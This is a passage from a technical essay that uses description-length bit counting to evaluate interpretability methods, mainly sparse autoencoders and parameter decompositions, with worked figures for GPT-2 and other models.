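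Storage capacity may explain the differences between network sizes. Judging by their dimensions, the networks have roughly 1,900, 30,000 and 208,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they could store about 7,000, 110,000 and 750,000 bits, while the list of training cores takes about 100,000 bits. The comparison is rough because the storage rate comes from other networks and data.

Wang and colleagues found generalization from the start and memorization later. This conflicts with Morris and colleagues' account, in which networks memorize until they run out of capacity and only then begin to generalize. The addition network memorized first and generalized later, so neither order holds for every task.

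The 20.93-bit baseline is available only because Wang and colleagues wrote the grammar. For ordinary text, an analyst has to use a reference model instead, and any general pattern the reference model misses counts as memorization.

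## Sparse autoencoders: the cost of the dictionary

Nobody has a ready-made grammar, like the one Wang and colleagues wrote, for a language model's activations, so researchers try to learn a vocabulary from the activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). With enough entries, an SAE's dictionary becomes a lookup table of activations, and the usual scores don't include the dictionary's length.

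### How researchers score an SAE

At each layer, the small language model GPT-2 represents every token (a word or part of a word) by an activation of 768 numbers. An SAE's dictionary holds many vectors of that length. An encoder gives every entry a coefficient, which is zero for nearly all entries on any one token. The decoder rebuilds the activation $x$ by adding up the active entries $w_j$, each multiplied by its coefficient $z_j$, and a fixed offset $b$:

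$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j w_j$$

Researchers usually judge an SAE by two numbers. L0 is the average number of active entries per token. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, which they often restate as the share of variance explained.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, describe these scores as parts of a communication problem. Sender and receiver agree on the SAE in advance, the sender transmits only the coefficients, and L0 represents the message length, or "rate". The SAE's own parameters "do not count toward the rate", which in a two-part code means treating the whole dictionary as shared knowledge.

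L0 therefore omits the bits needed to write down the dictionary entries and most of the bits needed to identify which entries are active. Naming an active entry takes 10 bits if the dictionary has 1,024 entries and 24 bits if it has 16 million, but the entry adds one to L0 in both cases. Reconstruction error doesn't include any of these bits either, and it tends to fall as the dictionary grows.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to numerical summaries of satellite data. Its main plot shows explained variance against L0, with dictionary size indicated only by marker size. At an L0 of 16, going from 512 to 2,048 entries changed the explained variance by less than one percentage point. Although L0 is the same for both, the larger dictionary takes four times as many bits, and naming 16 of its entries takes about 132 bits per pixel instead of 99.

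In the same experiments, SAEs with untrained dictionaries left 22% of the variance unexplained at an L0 of 16, compared with 2.7% for trained ones. By the residual formula, training the entries saves about 1.5 bits per number in an activation. If the untrained entries are random, a receiver can rebuild them from a short seed, but the message has to include the trained entries.

Omitting the dictionary does no harm when the SAEs being compared have dictionaries of the same size. *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, compares two ways of training SAEs at matched L0, separately for dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 entries. Within each size, the number of omitted bits is almost the same for both methods, so it cancels out. It wouldn't cancel in a comparison between sizes, because for activations of 768 numbers at 7 bits each, the smallest dictionary takes about 22 million bits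 and the largest about 350 million.

Some researchers also report how much of the dictionary is in use. *D-Scope* (2026), which studies image generators, gives the share of entries that were active at least once in the preceding 256,000 training tokens. That share can reveal unused entries but not a lookup table, because a table with one entry for each of those tokens would have every entry in use. Held-out data is a better safeguard against memorized activations, and *D-Scope* computes its reconstruction scores on 1,000 held-out prompts.

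### One entry for every activation

If an SAE's dictionary contained every activation in the data set, each token would need only one active entry. L0 would be 1 and the reconstruction would be perfect, so an analyst who looked only at L0 and reconstruction error would rate this the best possible SAE.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, shows that the usual training objective also leads to the same result if the dictionary has no size limit. L0 is hard to minimize directly, so standard SAEs minimize the squared error plus an L1 penalty, which is a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. The entries all have length one so that an SAE can't shrink its coefficients by enlarging its entries.

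Suppose an activation, measured from the offset, is the sum of two perpendicular entries with coefficients 3 and 4. The penalty applies to the sum of the coefficients, which is 7. A new entry in the same direction as the activation reconstructs it equally well with a coefficient of 5. The same replacement lowers the penalty whenever two entries in different directions are active on the same token, so with unlimited entries the optimum never has more than one active on a token.

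Dorrell shows that, for $N$ activations, the problem can be restated as a convex one, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum, once the dictionary has room for $N(N+1)/2$ entries. One entry per activation is then a global optimum, a result Dorrell traces to earlier work by Bach and colleagues. Narrower dictionaries can sometimes reach the same optimum, because activations on the same ray from the offset can share an entry and those very close to the offset don't need one. If the activations are single numbers, two entries are always enough, but in 768 dimensions two activations will hardly ever lie on exactly the same ray.

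Dorrell calls the setting unrealistic, since a million tokens would require room for about 500 billion entries. The proof also gives each activation its best possible coefficients, whereas a real encoder has to compute them. The proof is useful in practice because it explains why larger SAEs keep dividing their concepts more finely. Researchers have seen a "maths" entry in a small SAE split into entries for geometry and topology in a larger one, and nothing in the objective stops this splitting before the data run out.

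The pressure to add entries also exists in small dictionaries. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) starts from a concept that occupies several dimensions, such as the months, which form a ring in the activations of the language model Mistral-7B. Two perpendicular entries can reproduce every point on a flat ring exactly, but Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding a third can still lower the L1-penalized error. They do not extend this result to SAEs that fix the number of active entries instead of using an L1 penalty.

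If only one entry can be active at a time, the number of entries needed grows with the required accuracy. Keeping the error below 1% of the ring's radius takes 158 entries, even if coefficients can be negative. L0 falls from two to one, but the dictionary becomes 79 times as large. For the months in Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi compare 77 entries of a standard SAE with eight of the multi-dimensional groups that their own method learns.

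### MDL-SAEs

The first full attempt to score SAEs by description length came from Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*. They imagine sending activations to a friend who will accept a certain error. The message contains the coefficients $z$ for each token and the decoder that turns them back into activations:

$$\text{description length} = |z| + |\mathrm{Dec}|$$

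This is a proper two-part code, apart from the remaining error. Ayonrinde and colleagues then observe that the first term grows with the data set while the second stays constant, so that the first dominates when there are enough data. From there on, their calculations leave the decoder out. For a dictionary of $D$ entries and coefficients of $B$ bits each, they give an upper bound on what remains:

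$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Each active entry needs $\log_2 D$ bits to identify it and $B$ bits for its coefficient. This bit count already improves on L0 because each active entry takes more bits to identify in a larger dictionary.

To choose an SAE, they set an error tolerance, train several SAEs that stay within it, and round the coefficients as coarsely as it permits. For each dictionary entry, they then calculate the entropy of the rounded coefficients, which is the average number of bits an ideal code would need per coefficient. They add up these entropies for each SAE and select the one with the smallest total.

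In a test on the MNIST digits, SAEs with few entries and a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, while very wide SAEs with a low L0 learned entries that looked like whole digits from the data set. SAEs between these extremes gave the shortest description. Their entries resembled pen strokes and could be used for several digits. The whole-digit SAEs gave longer descriptions because identifying their entries took more bits, even without counting the bits needed to write down the entries themselves.

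With that charge, they would lose by more. An image has 784 pixels, so at the 5 bits Ayonrinde and colleagues used for coefficients, one entry takes 3,920 bits. Every thousand entries adds about 65 bits per image when spread over the 60,000 training images. The sweep also measured error on test images, which ruled out SAEs that merely stored the training set.

### A corrected figure for GPT-2

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the bound by comparing ways to send GPT-2's activations. A published SAE for layer 8, with an L0 of 65 and about 25,000 entries, takes $65 \times (7 + 14.61)$, or 1,405 bits per token, at 7 bits per coefficient. Sending the 768 raw numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

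The third is a table with an L0 of 1, which they put at 13,993 bits per token. They give it one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, so naming an entry takes $128 \times \log_2 50{,}257$, or 1,999 bits. Their figure is 7 times 1,999, but their own formula adds the 7 bits for the coefficient, which gives 2,006.

At 2,006 bits the table is still longer than the SAE, but it is now much shorter than the raw activations. That figure also assumes too many entries. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe a dictionary with a row for each activation in the data set, so a million tokens need at most a million rows. Identifying a row takes 20 bits, so with the coefficient the table needs only 27 bits per token, about 2% of the SAE's 1,405. A scorer who applied the bound without the decoder term would therefore choose the lookup table.

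### Putting the dictionary back

Ayonrinde and colleagues don't calculate the decoder term for GPT-2, but we can estimate it from their figures. A dictionary of 25,000 entries with 768 numbers each, at 7 bits per number, takes about 134 million bits. Spread over a million tokens, that is 134 bits per token, which raises the SAE's total from 1,405 to 1,539 bits per token. We don't count the encoder because the receiver doesn't need it.

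A table with one entry per token needs another 5,376 bits for each token it covers, however many it already contains:

| Tokens | SAE's dictionary, bits per token | SAE in total | Table without its dictionary | Table in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13,440 | 14,845 | 20 | 5,396 |
| 100,000 | 1,344 | 2,749 | 24 | 5,400 |
| 1 million | 134 | 1,539 | 27 | 5,403 |
| 100 million | 1 | 1,406 | 34 | 5,410 |

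The table is always slightly longer than the raw activations, because it contains them all and adds a name and a coefficient for each. The decoder term becomes negligible for a fixed dictionary, as Ayonrinde and colleagues correctly say, but not when the analyst is choosing the dictionary's size, because the size can then grow with the data. This is the growth test from earlier, applied after refitting.

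The first row shows the opposite danger. With 10,000 tokens, the SAE has more entries than there are activations to explain, and its total is almost three times that of the raw numbers. Its total becomes smaller only after about 34,000 tokens, and that is without counting the bits needed to encode its errors. Someone who trains an SAE on billions of tokens and uses it to explain a few thousand should therefore say which set of tokens the dictionary's bits are divided over.

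The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an SAE with 16 million entries for activations of the much larger model GPT-4. Even with only 768 numbers per entry, this dictionary would take 86 billion bits, and the data would need to contain more than 860 million tokens to bring that below 100 bits per token. The total should exclude dead entries, which are never active, because the sender can leave them out. According to the survey, up to 90% of the entries in very wide SAEs can be dead without countermeasures, but changes to training reduced this to 7% for the GPT-4 dictionary.

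These totals are rough. The dictionary numbers and raw activations can be negative, so they may need an eighth bit for the sign. The bound also encodes the 65 active entries one by one, but encoding them as an unordered set would take about 647 bits instead of 950. That would reduce the SAE's coefficients and selections from 1,405 to about 1,102 bits per token.

### The error that remains

The comparison with 5,376 bits also favours the SAE because the two codes differ in accuracy, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. The raw numbers reproduce the activations to the full 7-bit precision, while the SAE explains only 93% of their variance. To get the same precision from the SAE, a receiver also needs the residual.

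By the residual formula, explaining 93% of the variance saves 1.92 bits per number, or about 1,470 bits per token, so about 3,900 of the original 5,376 bits must still be sent. An ideal code could also send the raw activations without any SAE, with 7% of the variance unexplained, in about 1,470 bits. Most of the SAE's apparent advantage came from comparing messages of different accuracy.

Dorrell tested the layer-8 SAE from the same public release on about 65,000 tokens of web text, after removing the marker that opens each text, whose activations are extreme outliers. It left 14% of the variance unexplained, twice as much as in Ayonrinde and colleagues' figure. The result depends on which of the two one accepts:

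| Variance explained | Residual bits saved | SAE's bits, entries named one by one | SAE's bits, entries named as a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 1,473 | 1,539 | 1,237 |
| 86% | 1,089 | 1,539 | 1,237 |

The last two columns include the dictionary's bits, spread over a million tokens. The SAE saves more bits than it takes in only one of the four comparisons.

These calculations assume that the residuals are normally distributed, that the SAE explains the same share of variance in each of the 768 numbers, and that the code for the raw activations treats those numbers separately. If the shares vary, the estimate can be far off. A code that used the correlations between the numbers would describe the raw activations in fewer bits, making the SAE less competitive. But the SAE's code could also be shortened by giving shorter codewords to the dictionary entries that are active most often.

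So it is unclear whether this SAE compresses GPT-2's activations at all. It could still be useful if it doesn't, because a more compact code for raw activations may be impossible to read. For this reason, Ayonrinde and colleagues also require what they call independent additivity, which means that a reader should be able to understand each active entry separately and then understand the activation as their sum. Code length can help to choose between SAEs that meet this requirement, but it can't show that they meet it.

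### When another entry is worth its bits

A larger dictionary isn't always closer to a lookup table, since some new entries save more bits than they take. Ayonrinde and colleagues model the choice of whether to add an entry with two concepts, A and B, each present or absent. An SAE can have one entry for each concept and use both when both are present, or it can have three entries that are never active together: A alone, B alone, and the combination.

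The second option always has the lower L0, because the combination counts once instead of twice. Its description can still be longer. Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, and the code treats every entry separately:

| Tokens with both | L0, two entries | L0, three entries | Bits per token, two entries | Bits per token, three entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
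| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

When the concepts are independent, the third dictionary entry lengthens the description even without counting the bits needed to write down the entry itself. It saves 0.253 bits per token when the concepts usually occur together. In GPT-2 the entry would take 5,376 bits to write down, so it would shorten the total description only after about 21,000 tokens.

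The third entry saves bits only when the code treats each entry separately. A code based on how often A and B occur together would need 0.680 bits per token with either dictionary, so the third entry would only add to the total. A scorer should therefore check whether a better code for the old entries would save as much as a new entry.

Nested concepts are another case in which L0 and bits rank dictionaries differently. Every bird is an animal, so a sender can first say whether an animal is present and mention birds only if it is. If animals occur on 10% of tokens and half of them are birds, this takes 0.569 bits per token, slightly less than the 0.573 bits for separate "bird" and "other animal" entries. But L0 rises from 0.10 to 0.15, because a bird now activates two entries. Dorrell proves that an SAE at the optimum of the L1 objective never has an entry that is active only when another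 entry is active. The objective can therefore split a hierarchy regardless of how the network represents it.

A penalty on dictionary length discourages splitting concepts but encourages merging them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) imagines a language with the word "sidewalktree". If trees stand only on sidewalks, the word saves both vocabulary and description length. But describing a tree without a sidewalk requires another word for "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" become the better choice once such trees have to be described. Mencattini and colleagues find the same effect in small SAEs trained on artificial data. With few entries and a low limit on L0, the SAEs reduced their error by merging concepts that often occurred together. The shortest dictionary can therefore contain entries that mix several concepts, and no length penalty will correct this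 if the concepts rarely occur apart.

*Evaluating Explanations* treats enlarging the dictionary without a clear justification as a sign of an ad hoc explanation, and credits MDL-SAEs with "some guidance" against it. The guidance is limited because, without the decoder term, the only penalty for a larger dictionary is the longer name needed to identify each active entry. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active entry, or 65 bits per token for the GPT-2 SAE, regardless of the size of the data set.

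### Methods that charge for dictionary entries

Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, put a charge for entries into the training objective. If $X$ contains the data, $W$ the dictionary and $R$ the coefficient of each entry $k$ on each case $i$, they minimize

$$\|X - WR\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{k,i} |R_{ki}| + \lambda_2 \sum_k \max_i |R_{ki}|.$$

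The first two terms are the usual error and L1 penalty. The third is a penalty that sums each entry's largest coefficient anywhere in the data, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two penalties. An entry that peaks at 0.8 adds 0.8 to this sum, whether it reaches that value on one case or a thousand. Like a dictionary cost, the third term applies once per entry, so frequent use spreads it over many cases. Zhao and colleagues prove that dropping an entry improves the objective when its use is rare or weak enough relative to the error it removes. A dictionary with one entry per datapoint is the most exposed to this penalty.

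In a test on small patches of photographs, the method started with 128 dictionary entries and ended up using 19, compared with 61 for a common type of SAE. Its error was slightly smaller (0.099 against 0.104). At 7 bits per pixel value, the 19 entries would take about 8,500 bits and the 61 about 27,300. Over the 2,000 training patches, that is 4 bits per patch instead of 14. Training took 44 seconds, compared with 3 for the SAE.

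*A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) identifies the third term with $L(H)$ up to a constant factor, and the error and L1 penalty with the data bits. The third term is only a loose count of bits. An entry whose largest coefficient is 0.1 adds an eighth as much to it as one whose largest coefficient is 0.8, although both vectors take the same number of bits to write down. The term also doesn't depend on how many numbers a vector contains. The objective can steer training towards small dictionaries, but its value is not a message length, so one would still have to add up the bits afterwards.

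Those bits are easier to count when the entries are made of discrete symbols. *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) describes an AI agent's successful action sequences with a dictionary of reusable phrases, each a short series of basic skills. A phrase of three skills chosen from 16 takes 12 bits, plus a few to state its length. The method adds up these bits, spreads them over the successful sequences and chooses the dictionary with the smallest total.

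The most complete account for activations comes from Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*. They replace single entries with blocks of $b$ directions that switch on and off together, so that a curved or multi-dimensional concept can occupy one block. To compare blocks with ordinary SAEs, they calculate the bits per activation as

$$\log_2\binom{G}{k} + L(z) + L(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(W).$$

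The description length of each activation has four terms: the choice of $k$ active blocks out of $G$, the coefficients within those blocks, the residual down to a stated tolerance, and the activation's share of the dictionary, which is spread over $N$ activations. Each fitted number in the dictionary is counted as $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ bits, and a block of $b$ directions in $d$ dimensions has $b(d-b)$ such numbers. The remaining numbers would only specify a rotation within the block, which doesn't change what the block can represent.

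Selecting directions in blocks takes far fewer bits than selecting them individually. Naming 16 of 8,192 blocks of three directions takes 164 bits, while naming 48 of the same 24,576 directions takes 497. The two dictionaries take nearly the same number of bits, about 187 per activation when spread over a million activations.

Fel and colleagues trained 288 versions on activations of the vision model DINOv3. Reconstruction improved with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks, so they couldn't use it to choose the best version. To set a tolerance, they measured how far they could degrade the activations before the model's output became less useful. Classification got worse only after they removed about 20% of the variance, and depth estimation after about 10%. At the 20% level, blocks with perpendicular directions gave the shortest descriptions when each block had two to four directions,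 and they beat single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. For a second type of block, the best size was between one and three directions. The minima were shallow and the grid was coarse, so Fel and colleagues trust the advantage of blocks more than any particular block size.

In their main comparison, the number of blocks stays fixed while the blocks grow, so larger blocks also mean a larger dictionary. With 8,192 blocks and a million activations, going from one direction per block to three raises the dictionary's share from 63 to 187 bits per activation. With a billion activations, the share is below 0.3 bits in both cases, and the fourth term hardly affects the ranking. Any such total therefore has to be reported with the value of $N$.

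## Parameter decompositions and circuits: the cost of choosing parts for each input

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations, but not how its weights compute them. A parameter decomposition splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights, such that only a few components matter on any one input. Scores for these decompositions usually count the components in use. The total description length also includes the bits needed to describe every component and to identify the ones used on each input.

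### Splitting the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and look for other lists of the same length, called components, that sum to it. For example, if a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, they expect a single component to contain that fact, even though it may be spread over many neurons in several layers. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs that call for the fact.

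The components also have to be simple, or the whole network could count as one component. Braun and colleagues measure simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so a 768 × 768 matrix of rank one takes 1,536 numbers to write down instead of 589,824. A matrix of rank $r$ is the sum of $r$ such products.

The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, but each component took as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) therefore uses subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of single weight matrices. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues used such pieces to decompose their language model with 67 million parameters, for which ten thousand full-size components would contain 670 billion numbers.

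### A length for each input

In the simplest case, every component is a rank-one matrix in a single layer. Braun and colleagues describe what happens on an input by stating how strongly each component affects the output. With $C$ components and $\alpha$ bits for each strength, the full list takes $\alpha C$ bits. When most strengths are zero, the sender can save bits by listing only the active components. Each active component takes $\alpha$ bits for its strength and $\log_2 C$ bits to identify it.

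Two rank-one components that are always active together can share a name. With 1,000 components and $\alpha = 7$, they take 33.9 bits as separate components but only 24.0 bits as one component of rank two. For components of any rank, the length for an input $x$ is

$$L(x) = \sum_{\text{active } c} (\alpha\, r_c + \log_2 C),$$

where $r_c$ is the rank of component $c$, added up over all the network's matrices.

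The formula counts the bits needed to select components and specify their strengths, but not the bits needed to describe the components themselves. At 7 bits per number, a rank-one piece of a 768 × 768 matrix takes 10,752 bits to write down. With the values above, the formula adds 17 bits to the description length of each input that uses the piece and nothing to the others.

Braun and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as setting the resolution of the decomposition. Every component ends up with rank one if $\alpha$ is very large, and all components merge into one, the original network, if it is zero. Naming the only component takes no bits, so in that case the formula assigns a length of zero to a copy of the network's weights.

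### One made-up component for each input

An analyst can also make the formula's total smaller by adding components. Bushnaq and colleagues warn about one such case, a lookup table with a made-up component for every training input. Requiring the components to add up to the network's weights does not exclude this table, because the analyst can add one more component, equal to the weights minus all the made-up components, and mark it as unimportant on every input. The sum is then exactly right, whatever the made-up components contain.

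For the addition network, suppose that a genuine decomposition has 100 rank-one components and uses 20 of them on each pair. Suppose also that a made-up component needs a total rank of four to produce one right answer. With $\alpha = 7$, the formula gives:

| Decomposition | Components | Active on each pair | Bits per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 100 | 20, each of rank one | 273 |
| Made up | 12,769 and a leftover | 1, of rank four | 42 |

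The made-up decomposition looks more than six times as good. Like the dictionary with one entry for every activation, it looks short only because nobody has counted its entries. It also fails the growth test, because every new pair adds another component. The leftover component is the trained network minus the made-up parts, yet it adds nothing to the score because no input is supposed to use it.

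Braun and colleagues had already described a version of this problem. Their made-up components are expert networks, each specialized in one of the original network's tasks, plus a final component that again makes the sum equal the original parameters. On each task, one expert is enough to match the original network's performance, although the experts need not reflect how that network works.

### Removing the unused parts in any combination

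Both papers remedy this by defining "unused" more strictly. The network must still work when an analyst removes any selection of the unused components, or removes them only partly, not just when the analyst removes all of them together. Under this definition, two components that cancel each other out both count as important, because removing only one changes the output even though removing both does not.

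Two addition pairs, $x$ and $y$, illustrate why this excludes the table. On input $x$, the made-up component for $y$ is unused, so the answer must be right whether or not that component is present. The same holds with $x$ and $y$ swapped, so the sum of the two components must give the right answer for both pairs. By the same argument, the sum of all 12,769 made-up components must give the right answer for every pair without help from the leftover. That sum is a single set of weights of the original size, so the analyst can no longer make up each entry independently of the others.

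This test doesn't require counting bits because it limits the table to what one network can hold, but that limit is high. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed about 28.3 million weights. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a network of that size could hold roughly 100 million bits of unrelated facts. If a network has memorized a thousand facts, a decomposition with one component per fact would describe it accurately and could pass the test, but the scorer would still have to add up the length of a thousand components.

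In the language model, about 9,767 subcomponents are unused at a typical position in a text. Even without partial removals, there are $2^{9{,}767}$ ways to keep or remove them, which is too many to try. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* removed unused parts by random amounts during training, in the hope of covering the possibilities well enough. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions of language models without an adversary, a deliberate search found combinations that made the predictions worse than random. Their 2026 method therefore trains against an adversary that carries out such a search.

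They then tested the finished decomposition with a new adversary and measured how far the predictions moved from those of the original model. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits that a sender would need to encode the original model's predicted tokens with the altered predictions. On the usual scale of natural logarithms, one unit is 1.44 bits:

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence | In bits per token |
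|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 5.5 |
| 160 | 25.3 | 36.4 |
| 320 | 40.2 | 58.0 |

Giving all 50,277 vocabulary tokens the same probability would add at most 15.6 bits. After 160 steps, the adversary therefore does far more damage than replacing the model with uniform guessing would, although it alters only parts that the decomposition marks as unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that even a correct decomposition shouldn't be expected to be completely robust. A network may contain more circuits than neurons, and each inactive circuit then adds a little noise to the computation. This noise normally averages out, but an unrestricted adversary could change the output by removing every circuit whose noise was negative and keeping every one whose noise was positive. To stop the adversary from tuning its choices to single inputs, the test applies the same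 removal strengths to 128 passages of text at once. They still think much higher robustness is achievable, but they don't know how much is enough for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the network.

Some evidence suggests that the stricter test discourages table-like decompositions in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues compared small and large versions of their decomposition and of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input. When they gave a transcoder eight times as many entries, 57% of the entries in the small version had more than one match in the large one, a sign that the larger transcoder was splitting them. The figure was 2.7% for their decomposition when they gave it eight times as many subcomponents.

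Part of that difference may arise because their subcomponents resembled each other less from one run to the next than the entries of ordinary transcoders did. Average similarity was about 0.5 for the subcomponents and 0.8 for the transcoder entries, where 1 is identical, and subcomponents that rarely have one match will also rarely have two. Better evidence is that the decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents and used only 9,972 after training on billions of token positions.

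### Penalties that resemble description lengths

During training, Bushnaq and colleagues penalize the number of important subcomponents at each position. This penalty does not favor separating two unrelated mechanisms that share a rank-one matrix. If each mechanism matters at 250 of 1,000 positions, with no overlap, the total count is 500 whether they share one subcomponent or have one each.

A frequency penalty breaks the tie in favor of the two separate subcomponents. A subcomponent that matters at $s$ positions adds $s \log_2(1+s)$ to the penalty, which comes to 4,484 for the shared subcomponent and 3,986 for the two separate ones together. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this form largely by trial and error, but they offer a description-length justification. An error in a frequently used subcomponent affects the output at more positions, so its numbers need higher precision to keep the total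 error down. If the damage grows with the square of the error, each number needs about $\frac12 \log_2 s$ bits plus a constant, which is the usual code length for a fitted number in minimum description length.

The penalty multiplies this precision by the number of uses, as if the sender wrote the subcomponent at every position, whereas a dictionary cost would count it once. In the addition example, a component that serves a single pair adds $\log_2 2$, or 1, so a full lookup table averages 1 per pair. A general component that serves all 12,769 pairs averages 13.6 per pair. The frequency penalty alone therefore favours the table, and only the removal test counteracts this preference.

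The leftover component of each weight matrix, written $\Delta$, is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. It always counts as unimportant, so the adversary may remove it. But $\Delta$ can have any rank, so it could contain complicated computations that an imperfect removal test would miss. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also penalize the average square of its entries, which training reduced to 0.0000024.

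The leftover is small enough to have little effect on the outputs. Removing it while keeping every subcomponent raised the model's average loss on text from 2.71 to 2.72. But a receiver who has to rebuild the weights still needs the leftover as a residual. Its entries have a typical size of 0.00155, so at a step of 0.0001 the residual formula gives about 6 bits per weight, or 170 million bits for the 28.3 million weights. The penalty on squares reduces the number of bits but does not measure it.

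After training, Bushnaq and colleagues can group subcomponents from different matrices into larger components. They choose the grouping that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ the number of positions at which group $i$ matters and $r_i$ its rank. This is the formula of Braun and colleagues added up over a data set. Like Ayonrinde and colleagues, they leave out the bits for the dictionary as a one-time cost.

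The omission does little harm here, because grouping doesn't change which subcomponents the sender has to write down. Grouping adds only a few bits per subcomponent to record which group it belongs to. As with SAEs, the omission would matter when comparing decompositions with different numbers of subcomponents.

The value of $\alpha$ has a large effect on the result. Take two rank-one subcomponents that matter equally often, and let $q$ be the share of one's uses on which the other matters too. Merging them shortens the total if

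$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

With 9,972 groups and an $\alpha$ of 6.6, merging two groups is worthwhile when they coincide more than half the time. But Bushnaq and colleagues interpret the second term as the number of bits needed to send the raw matrices to someone who wants to understand one input in isolation. At 7 bits per number, $\alpha$ would then be 10,752 for a 768 × 768 matrix, and merging would be worthwhile only above 99.9%. They did not tune $\alpha$ carefully and rarely used the groups, because most subcomponents were easy enough to interpret on their own.

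### The price of a selection

On average, 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents matter at each position in a text. Naming them one at a time would take 2,723 bits, but naming them as a set takes only

$$\log_2\binom{9{,}972}{205} \approx 1{,}436 \text{ bits.}$$

This is an upper estimate, because a better code would give short names to common subcomponents. In a discussion of the work, Bushnaq and colleagues mention two such subcomponents, which direct attention to the previous token and matter on almost every token.

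At 15.6 bits per token, writing out a passage of 512 tokens takes about 8,000 bits, while the selections for that passage take about 735,000. The model's 28.3 million weights take 198 million bits at 7 bits each, and the selections exceed that after about 138,000 positions. The subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many come from the larger matrices. Spread over a million positions, they add between 107 and 268 bits per position, much less than the selections.

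Even with these bits, the description is only approximate. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the important subcomponents, the model's loss on text was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. This adds about a third of a bit per token to the encoded length of the text.

The selection at each position depends only on the text and the network, so a receiver who had a way to work it out would not need it in the message. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a separate network to do this. It reads 27,648 activations from the language model and estimates the importance of every subcomponent. The published dimensions give its size:

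| Part of the selecting network | Dimensions | Parameters, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 27,648 × 2,048 | 56.6 |
| Attention in 8 layers | 8 × 4 × 2,048 × 2,048 | 134.2 |
| Other processing in 8 layers | 8 × 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 268.4 |
| Output layer | 2,048 × 38,912 | 79.7 |
| Total | | about 539 |

The selecting network is eight times as large as the language model and 19 times as large as the part it helps to explain. At 7 bits per parameter it takes 3.8 billion bits, so sending it would take fewer bits than listing the selections only if there were more than about 2.6 million positions.

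A natural reply is that this network is a training device and not part of the explanation. It only estimates a fact about the language model, namely whether the model can do without a subcomponent on a given input. Other methods could take its place. Braun and colleagues, for example, used gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A reader who has the list of subcomponents doesn't need the network that selected them, just as a reader of an SAE's coefficients doesn't need the encoder.

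This reply is correct as long as the scorer counts the list. The sender can transmit either the selections or something that computes them, and the total must include whichever is sent. The total is incomplete if the scorer leaves out the selecting network because it is only a training device and also leaves out the selections because they follow from the input.

Another reason to count selections is that they could in principle encode the next token, regardless of how the network computes it, since there are far more than 50,277 ways to choose 205 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues note that they could easily get almost perfect predictions from the selected parts alone by training for that, but that this would not show they had captured more of the computation. A test with adversarial removals makes it harder to encode the token this way, because the selection must also work when other parts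 are present.

### Counting parts when their sizes differ

Bushnaq and colleagues compared how much accuracy their subcomponents and two kinds of transcoder kept for a given number of active elements, but these elements differ in size. A subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, while an entry in an ordinary transcoder stands in for part of a whole layer. An entry in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. In a model with four layers and activations of 768 numbers, an entry that writes to all four layers takes 3,840 numbers, while an ordinary transcoder entry takes 1,536.

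Bushnaq and colleagues therefore used three counts: active elements per module, active elements per reconstructed layer, and total active parameters. Their parameter decomposition did better on all three than transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce the output of each layer. Some transcoders did better than the decomposition when they were trained, like it, to reproduce the model's final output, but they had learned to compensate for each other's errors. When the researchers changed how errors passed between layers, the added loss of these transcoders grew by a factor of three to 20, while that of the decomposition stayed between 0.32 and 0.42.

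Counting active parameters corrects for the size of the parts used on one input, but it leaves out the parts that other inputs use and the names that distinguish them.

### Circuits and what replaces the missing parts

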